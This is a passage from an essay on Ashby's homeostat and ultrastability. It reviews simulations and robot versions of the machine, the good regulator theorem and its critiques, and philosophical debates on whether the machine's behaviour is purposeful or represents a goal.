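There were few runs, but in both trials success became rarer with each increase in size. The averages leave out the runs that failed, so they make the search look shorter than it was. The nine runs with ten units took more than 17 hours of computer time in total, and none succeeded.

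Even these results depended on help from the programmer, Capehart, who had made each unit's effect on itself negative in all the runs with four or more units, so that every variable tended to return to the centre on its own. When he let the signs of these effects vary at random, only one of nine four-unit runs adapted to the alternating environments, and none of nine adapted to training.

Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, got much better results with simulated networks that resemble Ashby's machine less. He simulated 1,000 networks of each type. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total into an output between 0 and 1, using a function made of three straight segments. The output has to stay within a target range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. In one version, a unit outside the range replaces its function with a random new one, and networks of up to 50 units almost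 always settled within about 30 time steps. In the other version, a unit replaces only the strengths of its incoming connections, which is closer to what Ashby's uniselectors did. Some of these units never settled, because no input to their fixed functions could produce an output in the target range.

Fifty units could settle so quickly because the task was easier. A unit in the successful version can draw a function that gives a middling output for almost any input, so the other units have little effect on it. A magnet in the homeostat cannot escape the others' influence in a comparable way. The connection strengths in Williams's model also lie between 0 and 1, so connections cannot change sign, whereas Ashby's tracings mainly recorded reversals of sign. Larger networks in the model were less likely to have every unit in range at a given time, and widening the target range helped a great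 deal.

Williams also tested whether his networks could cope with continual disturbance. He added a random amount, between 0 and 2, to the input of one unit in a network of four, and changed the amount every 25 time steps. At first the disturbed unit often left its range, and sometimes it set off changes throughout the network. This happened less over time, as the unit found functions that could tolerate all the disturbances. Ashby had predicted that disturbances would eliminate fragile fields in this way.

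Other simulations give less information about rates. In *The Daisystat*, Dyke showed one run of a four-unit homeostat in which each output had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. At time 200, he lowered one output by 1. All four units left their ranges, drew new random connection weights and settled into a different stable state. This version has no magnets with inertia.

Dyke then replaced the uniselectors with a simulated population of living things. His model has 100 kinds of individual, each with its own preferred levels of four environmental resources and its own effects on those resources, both assigned at random. A kind becomes more abundant when conditions are near its preferred levels, which increases its effects on the resources. Dyke raised one resource by 5 units at time 300. All four resources then changed until about time 600, when they settled at new levels. Changes in the population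 had stabilised the resources, as new switch positions stabilise the homeostat. However, the resources could settle at any level between 0 and 100, whereas Ashby's magnets had to stay near the centre. Dyke also showed only one such run.

Franchi's simulations kept Ashby's two feedback loops and his random switching. In *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013), Franchi reported that the simulations confirmed the overall results, but that Ashby's claims about the machine's adaptivity "need to be slightly weakened".

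### A homeostat on wheels

While arguing in 1952 that a machine's aim can be changed, Ashby suggested that a homeostat could move about and seek bright light. Battle (2014), in *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, tried this with a simulated robot whose controller was close to the original machine's design. The robot took longer to reach equilibrium with more units and less time with fewer connections between them. Two units with no direct connection were enough, and they could still affect each other because the robot's movements changed the light reaching its sensors.

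An online version, also called *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat*, lets visitors repeat Ashby's reversal test. Once the robot has found a stable solution, visitors can click to swap its two "eyes" and watch whether it becomes unstable and settles again. If the robot gets stuck in a "degenerate cycle", the instructions are to reload the page.

Battle then built a physical robot with two motors, one for each unit. Four light sensors around its body measured the direction of a single lamp and the overall brightness. Brightness was the main essential variable, and the robot had to keep it above 0.1 on Battle's scale. The two motor outputs also had limits, so that a runaway could not leave a motor stuck at full speed. The robot checked these variables every 3 seconds and drew new connection weights if any had passed its limit. Battle counted a set of weights as stable if it lasted 20 checks, or one minute.

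The robot had to find only four weights, which set the effects of two direction signals on two motors. Battle had fixed each unit's effect on itself at −0.7 and the effect of brightness on both units at 1. One set of weights it found was 0.10 and −0.72 for the left motor and 0.34 and 0.10 for the right. With these, the robot drove backwards round the lamp, with the left motor running faster than the right, and completed an orbit about every 6.7 seconds. Battle checked the weights with an equation solver, which found a steady solution with the lamp on the robot's right, where it had been during the orbit, and none with the lamp on its left.

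Unlike Ashby's machine, the robot had wheels, used a program to calculate its units' behaviour in small time steps, and had motors in place of magnets. Battle also added two routines. If the robot hit the lamp, it reversed for one second and drew new weights. If it strayed too far, it returned to a preset distance and direction before trying again. These routines let the robot recover from a failure, which Ashby's imagined aeroplane could not have done.

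Battle reported that the robot found many stable solutions, but not how many attempts it needed or how often it failed. He called many of the solutions degenerate because the robot just spun on the spot. Spinning kept the brightness constant and the motors within their limits, so the robot did not draw new weights, even though it was not seeking light in any ordinary sense.

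## Where is the goal if nothing represents it?

Battle's spinning robot passed its program's checks without seeking light. Ashby had explained how this can happen in *Design for a Brain* (1952), under the heading "The control of aim". He argued that an ultrastable system's goal depends on where its critical states lie and on what reaches them, so changing either one changes what the system seeks.

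### Changing the aim

Ashby's simplest case has a single variable, *x*. If the critical states lie at 0 and 5, the search ends only in a field that keeps *x* between those values. If the critical states move to 15 and 20, the old field no longer survives, and the search goes on until it reaches a field that keeps *x* between 15 and 20.

The goal can also change while the critical states stay where they are. Ashby imagined an ultrastable system, U, that acts on some outside quantity *a*. A transducer, which is any device that converts one quantity into another, sends U a signal that depends on *a*. U has its critical states at 0 and 10, so it keeps only those settings that hold the signal between 0 and 10. If the transducer sends 5*a* − 20, the condition is

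0 ≤ 5*a* − 20 ≤ 10, or 4 ≤ *a* ≤ 6.

U will therefore go on changing its settings until it holds *a* within one unit of 5. If somebody replaces the transducer with one that sends 5*a* + 5 and leaves the critical states unchanged, U will hold *a* between −1 and 1 instead. In general, with a signal of 5*a* + *c*, U keeps *a* within one unit of 1 − *c*/5, so whatever controls *c* controls the goal. The tolerance depends on the multiplier, so with a signal of 10*a* − 45, U would hold *a* between 4.5 and 5.5.

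Ashby called the first version of U "5-seeking", which is slightly too strong, because nothing in the example draws *a* towards 5. If a setting lets *a* come to rest at 4.2, the signal is 1, which is well inside the limits, so the search keeps that setting.

In a more practical example, U is the light-seeking machine that Battle later tried to build. A red filter in the path of the light stops green light from reaching U, so U seeks red places and avoids green ones. A green filter has the opposite effect. U seeks heat if a transducer turns high temperatures into bright light, and cold if the transducer works in reverse.

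U can be identical in the machine that seeks red and the machine that seeks green. An engineer who took U apart and recorded every component would still not know which colour the machine sought, because that also depends on a piece of coloured glass outside U. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects to find the goal represented somewhere in the mechanism.

Ashby applied the same reasoning to animals. A mammal's sexual behaviour is complicated, and it appears when the concentration of a hormone in the blood rises. The hormone need not carry complicated instructions, because a parameter with only two values can switch a system between two goals, however elaborate the behaviour that reaches them. The complexity comes from the nervous system on which the hormone acts. Ashby added that natural selection had built the mechanisms that respond to the hormone with sexual behaviour.

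### The centre, the boundary and the limits of survival

In an aeroplane with an ultrastable pilot, at least three things could count as the goal: level flight, the roll at which the pilot starts to change its settings (say, 20 degrees), and the roll from which the aeroplane can't recover (say, 60 degrees). Ashby's usage varied. In 1952 he wrote that the homeostat "sought central positions", which treats the resting point as the goal. His rule for changing the goal mentions only the critical states. His definition of adaptation refers instead to the limits within which an animal can live.

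A thought experiment with the earlier two-unit example helps to separate them. The pair is stable when the product of the two connections is less than 1. Suppose the operator has set one connection to −2 and the uniselector has settled on 0.8 for the other. The product is −1.6, so the magnets return to the centre after a push. The operator then cuts the wire between the relay and the uniselector.

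If the operator pushes a magnet aside, both magnets swing back to the centre as before. An observer who only pushed magnets would never discover that the wire was cut. But if the operator reverses the hand-set connection from −2 to 2, the product becomes 1.6 and the magnets keep moving away from the centre. When they pass 45 degrees, the relay closes, but the uniselector does not move. With the wire intact, the uniselector would have drawn new values until the pair was stable again.

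The machine thus keeps correcting small disturbances after it has lost the boundary, because this correction depends only on the settings it already has. It has lost the ability to replace those settings when they stop working. (A setting that happened to be stable with both connections would hide the loss.)

The search never selects the centre, though the centre may look like the real goal and the boundary like just a safety device. A central magnet sends no output current, so magnets at rest in the centre stay there under every setting of the uniselectors. The settings differ in whether the magnets come back when something displaces them. The search keeps settings that bring the magnets back only because the others sooner or later carry a magnet to 45 degrees. If the resting point lay at 10 degrees instead, the relay would still leave the setting unchanged.

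The limits of survival fail a different test, because they have no influence on the pilot. Suppose ice forms on the aeroplane's wings, so that it can no longer recover from a roll of more than 15 degrees, and nobody adjusts the pilot. The pilot still changes nothing until the roll reaches 20 degrees, by which time the aeroplane is lost. The true limit explains only why a sensible designer, or natural selection, would put the pilot's boundary in one place rather than another.

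The goal of an ultrastable system in general is therefore best located in the boundary and whatever connects it to the outside world, since these alone determine which settings last. A settled homeostat returns to the centre, and the boundary and its connections keep the system within the limits of survival if someone has arranged them well. Battle's robot could go on spinning because spinning never took it past its boundary.

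*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) places the goal more firmly inside the system. It treats Ashby's essential variables as norms that the system itself specifies and that an ultrastable system reorganises to preserve. This reading fits an organism, whose own physiology determines how much glucose its blood must contain, better than it fits the homeostat. The homeostat's 45-degree limit is inside its case, but Ashby put it there, which matters for whether the purpose is the machine's own. The coloured filters also show that a limit inside a system does not by itself determine what the system will seek in the world.

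### Can a threshold represent a goal?

When a thermostat's owner turns the dial to 20 °C, most people would say that the dial's position represents the temperature the owner wants. The relay's threshold in the homeostat resembles the dial in some ways. It stays fixed while the magnets move, the machine's activity depends on which side of it they are on, and moving it changes the result. It can also be wrong, and many philosophers treat the possibility of error as a mark of representation.

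In the 1952 edition, Ashby wrote that if the critical states are not properly related to the limits of the essential variables, the system may seek an inappropriate goal, or may do nothing when those variables are dangerously near their limits. Animals show similar failures. An animal will usually spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but it will swallow a tasteless poison because the poison stimulates no nerve strongly.

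His most striking case was a seven-year-old girl, reported by Boyd and Nie, who seemed normal except that she could not feel pain. When she was one, someone noticed that her arm was crooked, and X-rays showed a recent fracture and dislocation. She had not complained, and she showed no pain when the doctors set the bones without an anaesthetic. Three months later she injured her other elbow in the same way. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she tore the skin from her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

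The girl's skin burned at the same temperature as anyone else's, but the damage had no effect on whatever would have changed her behaviour. In terms of Ashby's account of aim, the fault lay in what reached the critical states, as it does with the tasteless poison, so hers is not quite a case of a misplaced boundary. The aeroplane with ice on its wings does have a misplaced boundary, though the signal reaches it correctly.

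These errors are real, but they do not show that the threshold represents anything. A 30-ampere fuse is wrong for wires that overheat at 15 amperes, and the house may burn down because of it, but few people would say that the fuse makes a false statement about the wires. We can explain why it is wrong for the job without saying that it represents anything. The same is true of a relay that closes too late.

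The way the relay works strengthens the doubt. When the current reaches a certain level, the relay closes and the uniselector moves to its next position. That position doesn't depend on which way or how far the magnet swung, or on which settings the machine has already tried. No part of the homeostat describes the state in which all four magnets are central, compares two settings, or predicts the result of one. The machine can test a setting only by putting it into effect.

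Someone could still reply that the unit's output current represents the magnet's deviation, because the two are roughly proportional. Philosophers have argued over an almost identical case. The Watt governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed with two weighted arms on a spindle. The faster the engine ran, the further the arms swung outwards, and a linkage closed the throttle as they rose. As Tonneau recounts, van Gelder (1995) used the governor as an example of a machine without representations, and Bechtel (1998) objected that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the flywheel. Tonneau explains that van Gelder and Bechtel had different conceptions of representation.

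For van Gelder, a representation must stand in for some state of affairs and so enable the system to behave appropriately towards it. Correlation is not enough, since a great many things correlate with one another. By this standard the relay's threshold does not represent the goal, because it does not stand in for the central position or for safety, and we can explain every step of the search from the current at which the relay closes. On Bechtel's broader conception, the output current could count as representing the magnet's actual position, but that would still not be a representation of the goal.

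A test of whether the homeostat represents a goal should also allow for representations that direct instead of describing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, as in a command. Ward (2026) argues that philosophers have concentrated on states about what the world is like, although neuroscientists regularly ascribe content to motor commands and error signals too. A command to shut a door need not describe the door, so the absence of any description in the homeostat does not settle whether it represents a goal.

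The closing of the relay is the best candidate for a command, because it makes the uniselector move. But if it is a command, it means only "change the setting", which would be the same in a machine with any other goal. Including the condition that ends it gives "keep changing the setting until the magnet is within 45 degrees", which is an accurate summary of what happens but adds nothing to the wiring diagram. The limit also has no effect on which position the uniselector moves to next. The homeostat has a goal in the sense that a fixed condition determines which settings it keeps, but no representation of that goal guides which settings it tries.

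### Do the settings model the surroundings?

Even if nothing in the machine represents its goal, its final settings might represent its surroundings. The trial with the glass fibre suggests this, because the final settings worked only while the fibre joined the magnets. Conant and Ashby (1970) later concluded much more generally, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, that successful regulators must make models, and that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

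They illustrated regulation with a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. Disturbances such as the wind and the angle of the bird's flight affect the system *S*, which here consists of the bird and the gun. The regulator *R*, which is the hunter's brain, responds. The state of the system and the response together produce an outcome *Z*:

ψ: *R* × *S* → *Z*.

Some outcomes are good, namely those in which the shot hits the bird, and a good regulator would be one that always produces a good outcome. For the proof, however, Conant and Ashby used a different standard. They called regulation successful when it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread:

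*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit. If one has a probability of 75 per cent and the other 25, the entropy falls to about 0.81, and if one of them is certain, it is zero.

The proof has two steps. Suppose that in some state of the system, the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. It could then lower the entropy by shifting some probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one. A regulator whose entropy is already as low as possible leaves no room for this, so in any given state all its responses must lead to the same outcome. If there are several such responses, it may as well always use one of them, since the outcome will not change. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives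 exactly one response to each state of the system. In mathematical terms there is a function

*h*: *S* → *R*,

and this function is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model.

The proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay constant, or at least change slowly. It also requires each combination of state and response to have one definite outcome, an assumption that *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) question how well a regulator that closely matches its system can work when disturbances come in irregular bursts, like avalanches on a sandpile.

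The result is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that some equally successful regulators are not models, and called these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to the state of the system, as if it had perfect information. A regulator that merely copied its input to its output would then count as a model. So would one that gave the same response to every state, provided that response always led to the same outcome. In Wentworth's account, the theorem establishes that the regulator is equivalent to one that works out the state of the system and then responds to it. It does not follow that anything inside the regulator works out the state.

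Conant and Ashby began with a set of good outcomes, but their theorem does not use that set. It uses the entropy of the outcomes, which depends on how much they vary and not on whether they are good. The outcomes have zero entropy if a heating system keeps a bedroom at a constant 60 °C, or if a hunter always misses by the same distance.

The good regulator theorem applies only loosely to the homeostat, which stops at the first adequate setting even if another would do better. The homeostat is also what Conant and Ashby called an error-controlled regulator, one that acts only after something has gone wrong. They contrasted this with regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance, and used a cow to illustrate both. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when an icy wind strikes the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling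 first, because nerves in the skin have already responded to the cold. Conant and Ashby judged error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since it must leave some variation in the outcome. They concentrated on the other kind of regulator, though they held that the theorem covers both. The difference is easy to miss in popular accounts such as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), which uses a thermostat that measures random changes in the temperature outside. An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room it is heating.

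Wentworth also worked out when a regulator needs an internal model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, and some of its information must arrive early, so that it has to store that information until it acts. Storage must be limited enough that it keeps only what it needs. It must also face many possible problems and learn only later which one it has to solve, so that it can't know in advance which facts will matter. Under these conditions, the most compact thing it can store is a full set of probabilities for the possible states of the system. The homeostat stores something in the positions of its uniselectors, but it doesn't make the best decisions, nothing forces it to store as little as possible, and it has only one problem to solve.

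Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, rebuilt the theorem on a different idea of a model. They start with an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps, and with a "good set" *G* of joint states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set *R*, which must contain at least one joint state, lie wholly within *G*, and have no exits: once the pair is in *R*, it stays there. (This *R* is a set of states, and not the regulator of the 1970 paper.) An observer can then interpret each state *x* of the agent as a belief about the state *y* of the environment:

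ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

The agent in state *x* "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that would keep the pair inside *R*. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new inputs, meaning that the new beliefs never rule out a state that the old beliefs and the new input leave possible. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, and the theorem needs no assumption about entropy or perfect information.

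A drawback is that the model depends partly on the observer, who has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, which states count as good, and which regulating set to use. Virgo and colleagues do not expect the good set to be a physical property of the system, and they say another observer could attribute different norms and beliefs to it. They also accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open but has no changing states, so an observer can credit it only with a single belief that never changes. They place a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with every clue, at the other extreme.

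The final setting of a two-unit homeostat can carry information about its environment, but often doesn't. Suppose the operator's connection can be either −2 or 2, and an observer counts the pair as successful if it can withstand small pushes. A uniselector value of 0.8 is stable only with −2, so an observer who reads 0.8 on a settled machine can infer the operator's setting. A value of 0.3 is stable with both, so the observer can't infer the setting from it. If the operator's connection is −2 and the uniselector draws its values evenly between −1 and 1, it will stop somewhere between −½ and 1. Two-thirds of that range, from −½ to ½, is compatible with either connection. So in two out of three successful searches, on average, the final setting holds no information about the one feature of the environment that the operator can change.

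At a value of exactly 0, magnet 1 has no effect on magnet 2, and the pair is stable whatever the operator does. The search would then end with magnet 2 no longer responding to magnet 1. The settings can carry information about the surroundings, as they did with the glass fibre, but only when the condition that stops the search requires it.

### Defending the wrong condition

A regulator can do harm by competently defending a condition that no longer serves the system. Nguy (2026) calls this the misapplied-homeostat problem in *Allostatic Control Systems*. The aeroplane with icy wings is an example. The term "allostatic" comes from physiology, where allostasis means keeping an organism stable by changing what its body defends, often in anticipation of a demand. Engineers had used the idea before Nguy, who cites a 2010 robot architecture by Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues in which a higher-level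 regulator changed the desired values of the loops below it.

The homeostat's uniselectors change only its connections, and the limit stays at 45 degrees however often the magnets cross it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, describes ultrastability as a slow outer loop that revises the region of viable states when the system keeps leaving it, but the homeostat does not revise that region. Nguy correctly says that in Ashby's scheme the limits of the essential variables are the standard for adaptation and are not changed by it. Nguy adds that Ashby mentioned provisional changes of sub-goal in the 1960 edition as an important possibility, but left them out of his formal treatment.

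Nguy tested one way to revise a defended condition. In the simulation, a controller receives a score for each of 4,000 cases and acts on those whose score reaches a threshold. The penalty is 1 for acting on a false case and 2 for ignoring a genuine one. The share of genuine cases is 35 per cent for the first 1,000 decisions, then 15, then 65, then 35 again. The best threshold changes with this share, from about 0.50 to 0.55, then to 0.44 and back to 0.50. The controller never finds out whether it was right in a quarter of the cases, and finds out in the rest only after a random delay.

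The "allostatic" controller grouped decisions into batches of 50 and used a batch to move its threshold only if at least 35 answers had arrived, the batch was not too old, and it had not been used before. Nguy compared it with a controller that had the same rule for moving the threshold but used the most recent answers. Over 100 paired runs, the allostatic controller's costs were 1.51 per cent higher. It did worse in 71 runs, better in 24 and equally well in five. A fixed threshold also had lower costs than the allostatic controller.

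Delay seems to have been the main problem. On average, a batch did not have enough answers until the check 200 decisions after it began. After the first change in the share of genuine cases, the careful controller's threshold failed to get close to its new best value before the share changed again in 94 of 100 runs. After the second change, it failed in 88. The less careful controller was also slow but failed less often, in 81 runs after the first change and 77 after the second.

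Nguy calculated that a controller that knew of each change immediately, but could move its threshold no faster than the others, would have cut costs by about 5 per cent compared with the less careful controller. A delay of 150 decisions would have eliminated that gain. Nguy concluded that a system must be able to revise a bad goal faster than defending that goal harms the system. One simulated task can't show how other methods would perform, and Nguy did not test the rules about completeness, age and reuse separately, so any one of them might have caused most of the harm.

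Nguy's controller could adjust its threshold only because the penalties it used to compare possible thresholds were fixed. Nguy had set them at 1 and 2, and no part of the controller could change them. If the right penalty for a missed case rose to 10, the controller would still choose thresholds as though it were 2, just as the ultrastable pilot still waits for a roll of 20 degrees after ice has formed on the wings.

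## Is its behaviour purposeful, and is the purpose its own?

Ashby treated purpose as a kind of stability. If someone pushes a pendulum to one side, a force moves it back towards the centre. Ashby wrote in 1952 that a medieval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the centre. Every stable system returns to its resting state by a movement that matches the disturbance, and Ashby was content to call this goal-seeking as long as nobody read anything metaphysical into it.

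Ashby used the idea to answer the psychologist William McDougall, who in 1912 had contrasted a billiard ball with a guinea-pig. The ball stays where someone puts it. If pushed, it rolls until it loses momentum or a cushion deflects it. A guinea-pig taken from its hole and set down on the grass runs back, turns round each time someone pushes it away, and tries to get past any obstacle. McDougall thought this was characteristic of living things. Ashby replied that McDougall could hardly have chosen a clearer example of stability.

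An animal that goes round an obstacle has to move away from its goal for a while, and Ashby pointed out that stable systems do this too. The earlier two-unit example does it if the operator's connection is −2 and the uniselector's is 0.8. If magnet 1 is at its centre and someone pushes magnet 2 aside by 10 degrees, magnet 1 swings about 6 degrees away from the centre before both magnets come to rest. Ashby wrote that an observer who thought such a machine was alive might conclude "I believe *x* shows foresight". He thought this description was reasonable, and that it was equally reasonable to say the machine blindly obeys the laws of its nature.

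He gave an anti-aircraft gun as a more elaborate case. It receives radar pulses reflected from the target and from its own bursting shells, and adjusts its aim to bring the two together. He said nobody could distinguish it from a gun with a human crew by its behaviour alone.

This account is too broad, because it counts a pendulum's behaviour as purposeful. Other writers of the period tried to define purposeful behaviour more precisely, and the homeostat does well on most of their tests.

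### Behavioural tests

Rosenblueth and colleagues first classified behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object, as when a bird soars on the wind. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in their scheme. This excludes the pendulum, since the push supplies all the energy of the swing. The homeostat meets the condition because its power supply and valves drive the magnets.

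Purposeful behaviour must also be directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the common view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is made for a purpose, but its movement does not lead to any particular final state. But they called machines such as target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful". They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the error, the difference between the present state and the goal. A settled homeostat qualifies because the currents that push a magnet back grow with its distance from the centre.

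The search for new settings is harder to classify. Rosenblueth and colleagues held in 1943 that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. The homeostat's relay triggers the uniselector to move but doesn't direct it to a particular setting. By itself, the uniselector is close to a roulette wheel, which has no final condition. Ashby's circuit gives it one by stopping it when the magnets are back within their limits. The 1943 classification has branches for predictive and non-predictive feedback, but none for random trials that end with success.

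Ashby's account handles missing goals better than a definition of purpose that relies on signals from the goal. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to such a definition by pointing out that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole, where there is no mouse to send it signals. A homeostat with no stable combination available would similarly go on changing its settings for ever, but we can still say what it is searching for because we know what would stop it.

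Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a stricter test in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Ashby knew his work. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive (1952) has a journal page from that January on which he copied out Sommerhoff's question of how "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic, atoms" can produce activities that look purposeful. Sommerhoff's answer was *directive correlation*, which involves four things:

- *C*, an earlier event or condition that affects both the surroundings and the response;
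- *E*, the state of the surroundings at a later moment;
- *R*, the response at that same moment;
- *G*, the goal, which comes about later still.

The response is directively correlated with the surroundings if changing *C* within some range changes both *E* and *R*, and the resulting pairs lead to *G* while mismatched pairs do not. For the anti-aircraft gun, *C* is the aircraft's earlier course, *E* is where the aircraft is when the gun fires, *R* is the direction of the barrel, and *G* is a hit. A different course would have changed both the aircraft's position and the aim. Each aim would have hit the aircraft on the course that produced it and missed on the other.

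The two-unit homeostat can meet this definition. Let *C* be the operator's choice whether to reverse the hand-set connection *a*, *E* the value of *a* afterwards, and *R* the uniselector's value *b* once any search is over. Let *G* be the magnets' return after a push, which happens when *ab* is less than 1. Suppose the pair starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.8. If the operator leaves *a* alone, *b* stays at −0.8. If the operator reverses *a*, the pair becomes unstable and the uniselector searches until it reaches a stable value, for instance *b* = 0.7. The products are then −1.6 and −1.4, so the pair is stable in both cases. Swapping the two values of *b* would give products of 1.4 and 1.6, making the pair unstable in both cases. The uniselector's setting is therefore directively correlated with the operator's.

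If the search had ended at 0.3 instead, which is stable with either value of *a*, the machine would not have met the definition of directive correlation. This is odd, since a setting of 0.3, unlike 0.7, protects the machine against the next reversal. The definition covers only responses that fit one situation in particular, so it excludes a response that suits both.

The best-known behavioural test, associated mainly with the philosopher Ernest Nagel, has two parts, plasticity and persistence. In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), Nagel calls a process plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if the system changes to compensate for disturbances on the way. The homeostat is plastic in its movements, because the magnets return from many positions, and in its settings, because many values of *b* will do. It is also persistent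 in both, because the currents compensate for a push and the uniselectors compensate for a reversed connection or a glass fibre.

### A marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl also seems to pass Nagel's test. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if pushed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is clearly goal-directed and a pendulum coming to rest is clearly not, but a theory based on the tendency to reach some state has trouble separating them. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel used this resemblance to argue against treating goals as special to biology, comparing results about stability in mechanics with biologists' talk of persistence.

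The energy test excludes the marble, as it does the pendulum, but seems to do so for the wrong reason. A marble with a small motor that merely copied the pull of gravity would be no more purposeful.

Nagel gave a better reason, which was that the variables must be independent. In the bowl, the marble's position determines the force on it, so a marble to the right of the bottom is always pushed left. In a thermostat, the temperature and the gas flow are separate quantities, and only the maker's wiring pairs a high temperature with a low flow.

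This reply depends on what we hold fixed. Once the maker has wired a thermostat, its gas flow follows from the temperature as strictly as the force on the marble follows from its position. If we can imagine the thermostat wired differently, a critic can also imagine the marble on a dome instead of in a bowl.

A system that changes its own parameters does not need anyone to imagine the alternative. For a single unit of the homeostat with heavy drag, d*x*/d*t* = *ax*, which is also the equation for a slow marble on a surface of height

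*V*(*x*) = −½*ax*².

The surface is a bowl if *a* is negative and a dome if *a* is positive. An ordinary marble has only one surface, so if someone turns its bowl upside down, the marble rolls off and does not return. When the operator does the same to the homeostat by reversing a connection, the magnet moves outwards until it reaches 45 degrees. The uniselector then changes the surface, and keeps changing it until it is a bowl. A magnet 10 degrees from the centre may therefore meet an opposing force under one setting and an amplifying force under the next, so the magnet's displacement and the direction of the force on it are independent.

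A critic can still treat the whole machine as one big marble that rolls across a complicated landscape and stops in one of its many hollows. Ashby himself said that if we include the uniselectors among the variables, the homeostat has a single permanent field, like any other determined system. The marble description is correct, but it leaves out that the relays let the machine stop only in hollows that keep all four magnets within 45 degrees.

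The ability to change its own parameters therefore sets the homeostat apart from the marble, but it may not be enough for purpose. A river in flood can burst its banks and cut a new channel. If the new channel is too small, the river bursts out again, and the changes end when some channel can carry the flow. The water level corresponds to a magnet in the homeostat, the top of the bank is a critical state, and the course of the channel jumps from one value to another. This is roughly an ultrastable system, but hardly anyone would say that the river wants to stay between its banks. Ashby might not have objected to saying so, since one of his aphorisms, collected by the Cybernetics Society, is that when a machine breaks, "it changes its mind".

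Bedau explains the equilibrium problem in terms of value. The woodpecker gains something from finding a grub, but the pendulum and the river gain nothing comparable. If he is right, a purely behavioural test will always count too many systems as purposeful, and we have to ask who or what benefits from the homeostat's stability.

### Wiener's assessment

Wiener added a discussion of Ashby to the 1954 second edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), and it contains some of the highest praise that Ashby's idea ever received. He compared Ashby's idea with natural selection. Living things vary in many directions and the badly adapted ones disappear, so the survivors look as though something had designed them for a purpose. Likewise, in a machine with a haphazard structure, patterns of activity near equilibrium last for a long time and those far from it soon give way, so an observer will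 mostly see the lasting ones. Wiener wrote that purpose appears in such a system, though nobody built it purposefully, because "purposelessness is in its very nature transitory".

He then called Ashby's "unpurposeful random mechanism which seeks for its own purpose" one of the great philosophical contributions of the day, and predicted that it would be useful in automation.

The first statement is about the appearance of purpose, and the homeostat supports it. The second is that the machine looks for a purpose, which it does not do. It finds settings that satisfy a condition Ashby had already wired into the relays. Wiener came close to admitting this in his next sentence, which describes the machine that looks for purposes as one "designed to avoid certain pitfalls of breakdown".

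The comparison with selection also requires something to supply new patterns before a failure becomes final. It is not enough that unstable patterns do not last. The reversed autopilot's behaviour is transitory too, but nothing better replaces it, because the aeroplane crashes. Lasting is also not the same as having a purpose. A homeostat with its power switched off is more durable than one that is working, and Wiener noted that the most enduring "purpose" in the long run would be maximum entropy, the state in which all differences have evened out and nothing more happens.

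Wiener's praise commits him to less than it seems to. A few pages earlier, he had dismissed "life", "purpose" and "soul" as grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking. He considered whether a machine is alive to be a question about words, which we may answer however is convenient.

### Governed from outside

A group of researchers who took up Ashby's work in 2013 thought the question was more than verbal. In *Homeostats for the 21st Century?*, Franchi argued that scientists had borrowed ultrastability but left behind Ashby's more controversial view that adaptation to the environment governs every aspect of every form of life. If Ashby was right, Franchi wrote, life is fundamentally *heteronomous* (governed from outside) rather than *autonomous* (self-governing). Franchi wanted to recover this idea and use simulations to find out how far it could be taken, even though it conflicts with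 most of Western philosophy.

Ashby's writing offers plenty of support for this reading. In the preface of 1952 he wrote that encounters with the environment mark the nervous system "readily, extensively, and permanently", in a pattern that depends on the accidents of each encounter. In one aphorism he described the goals in evolution as "what a species has been forced to". The homeostat also fits the description, because once it has settled, it does nothing until someone disturbs it.

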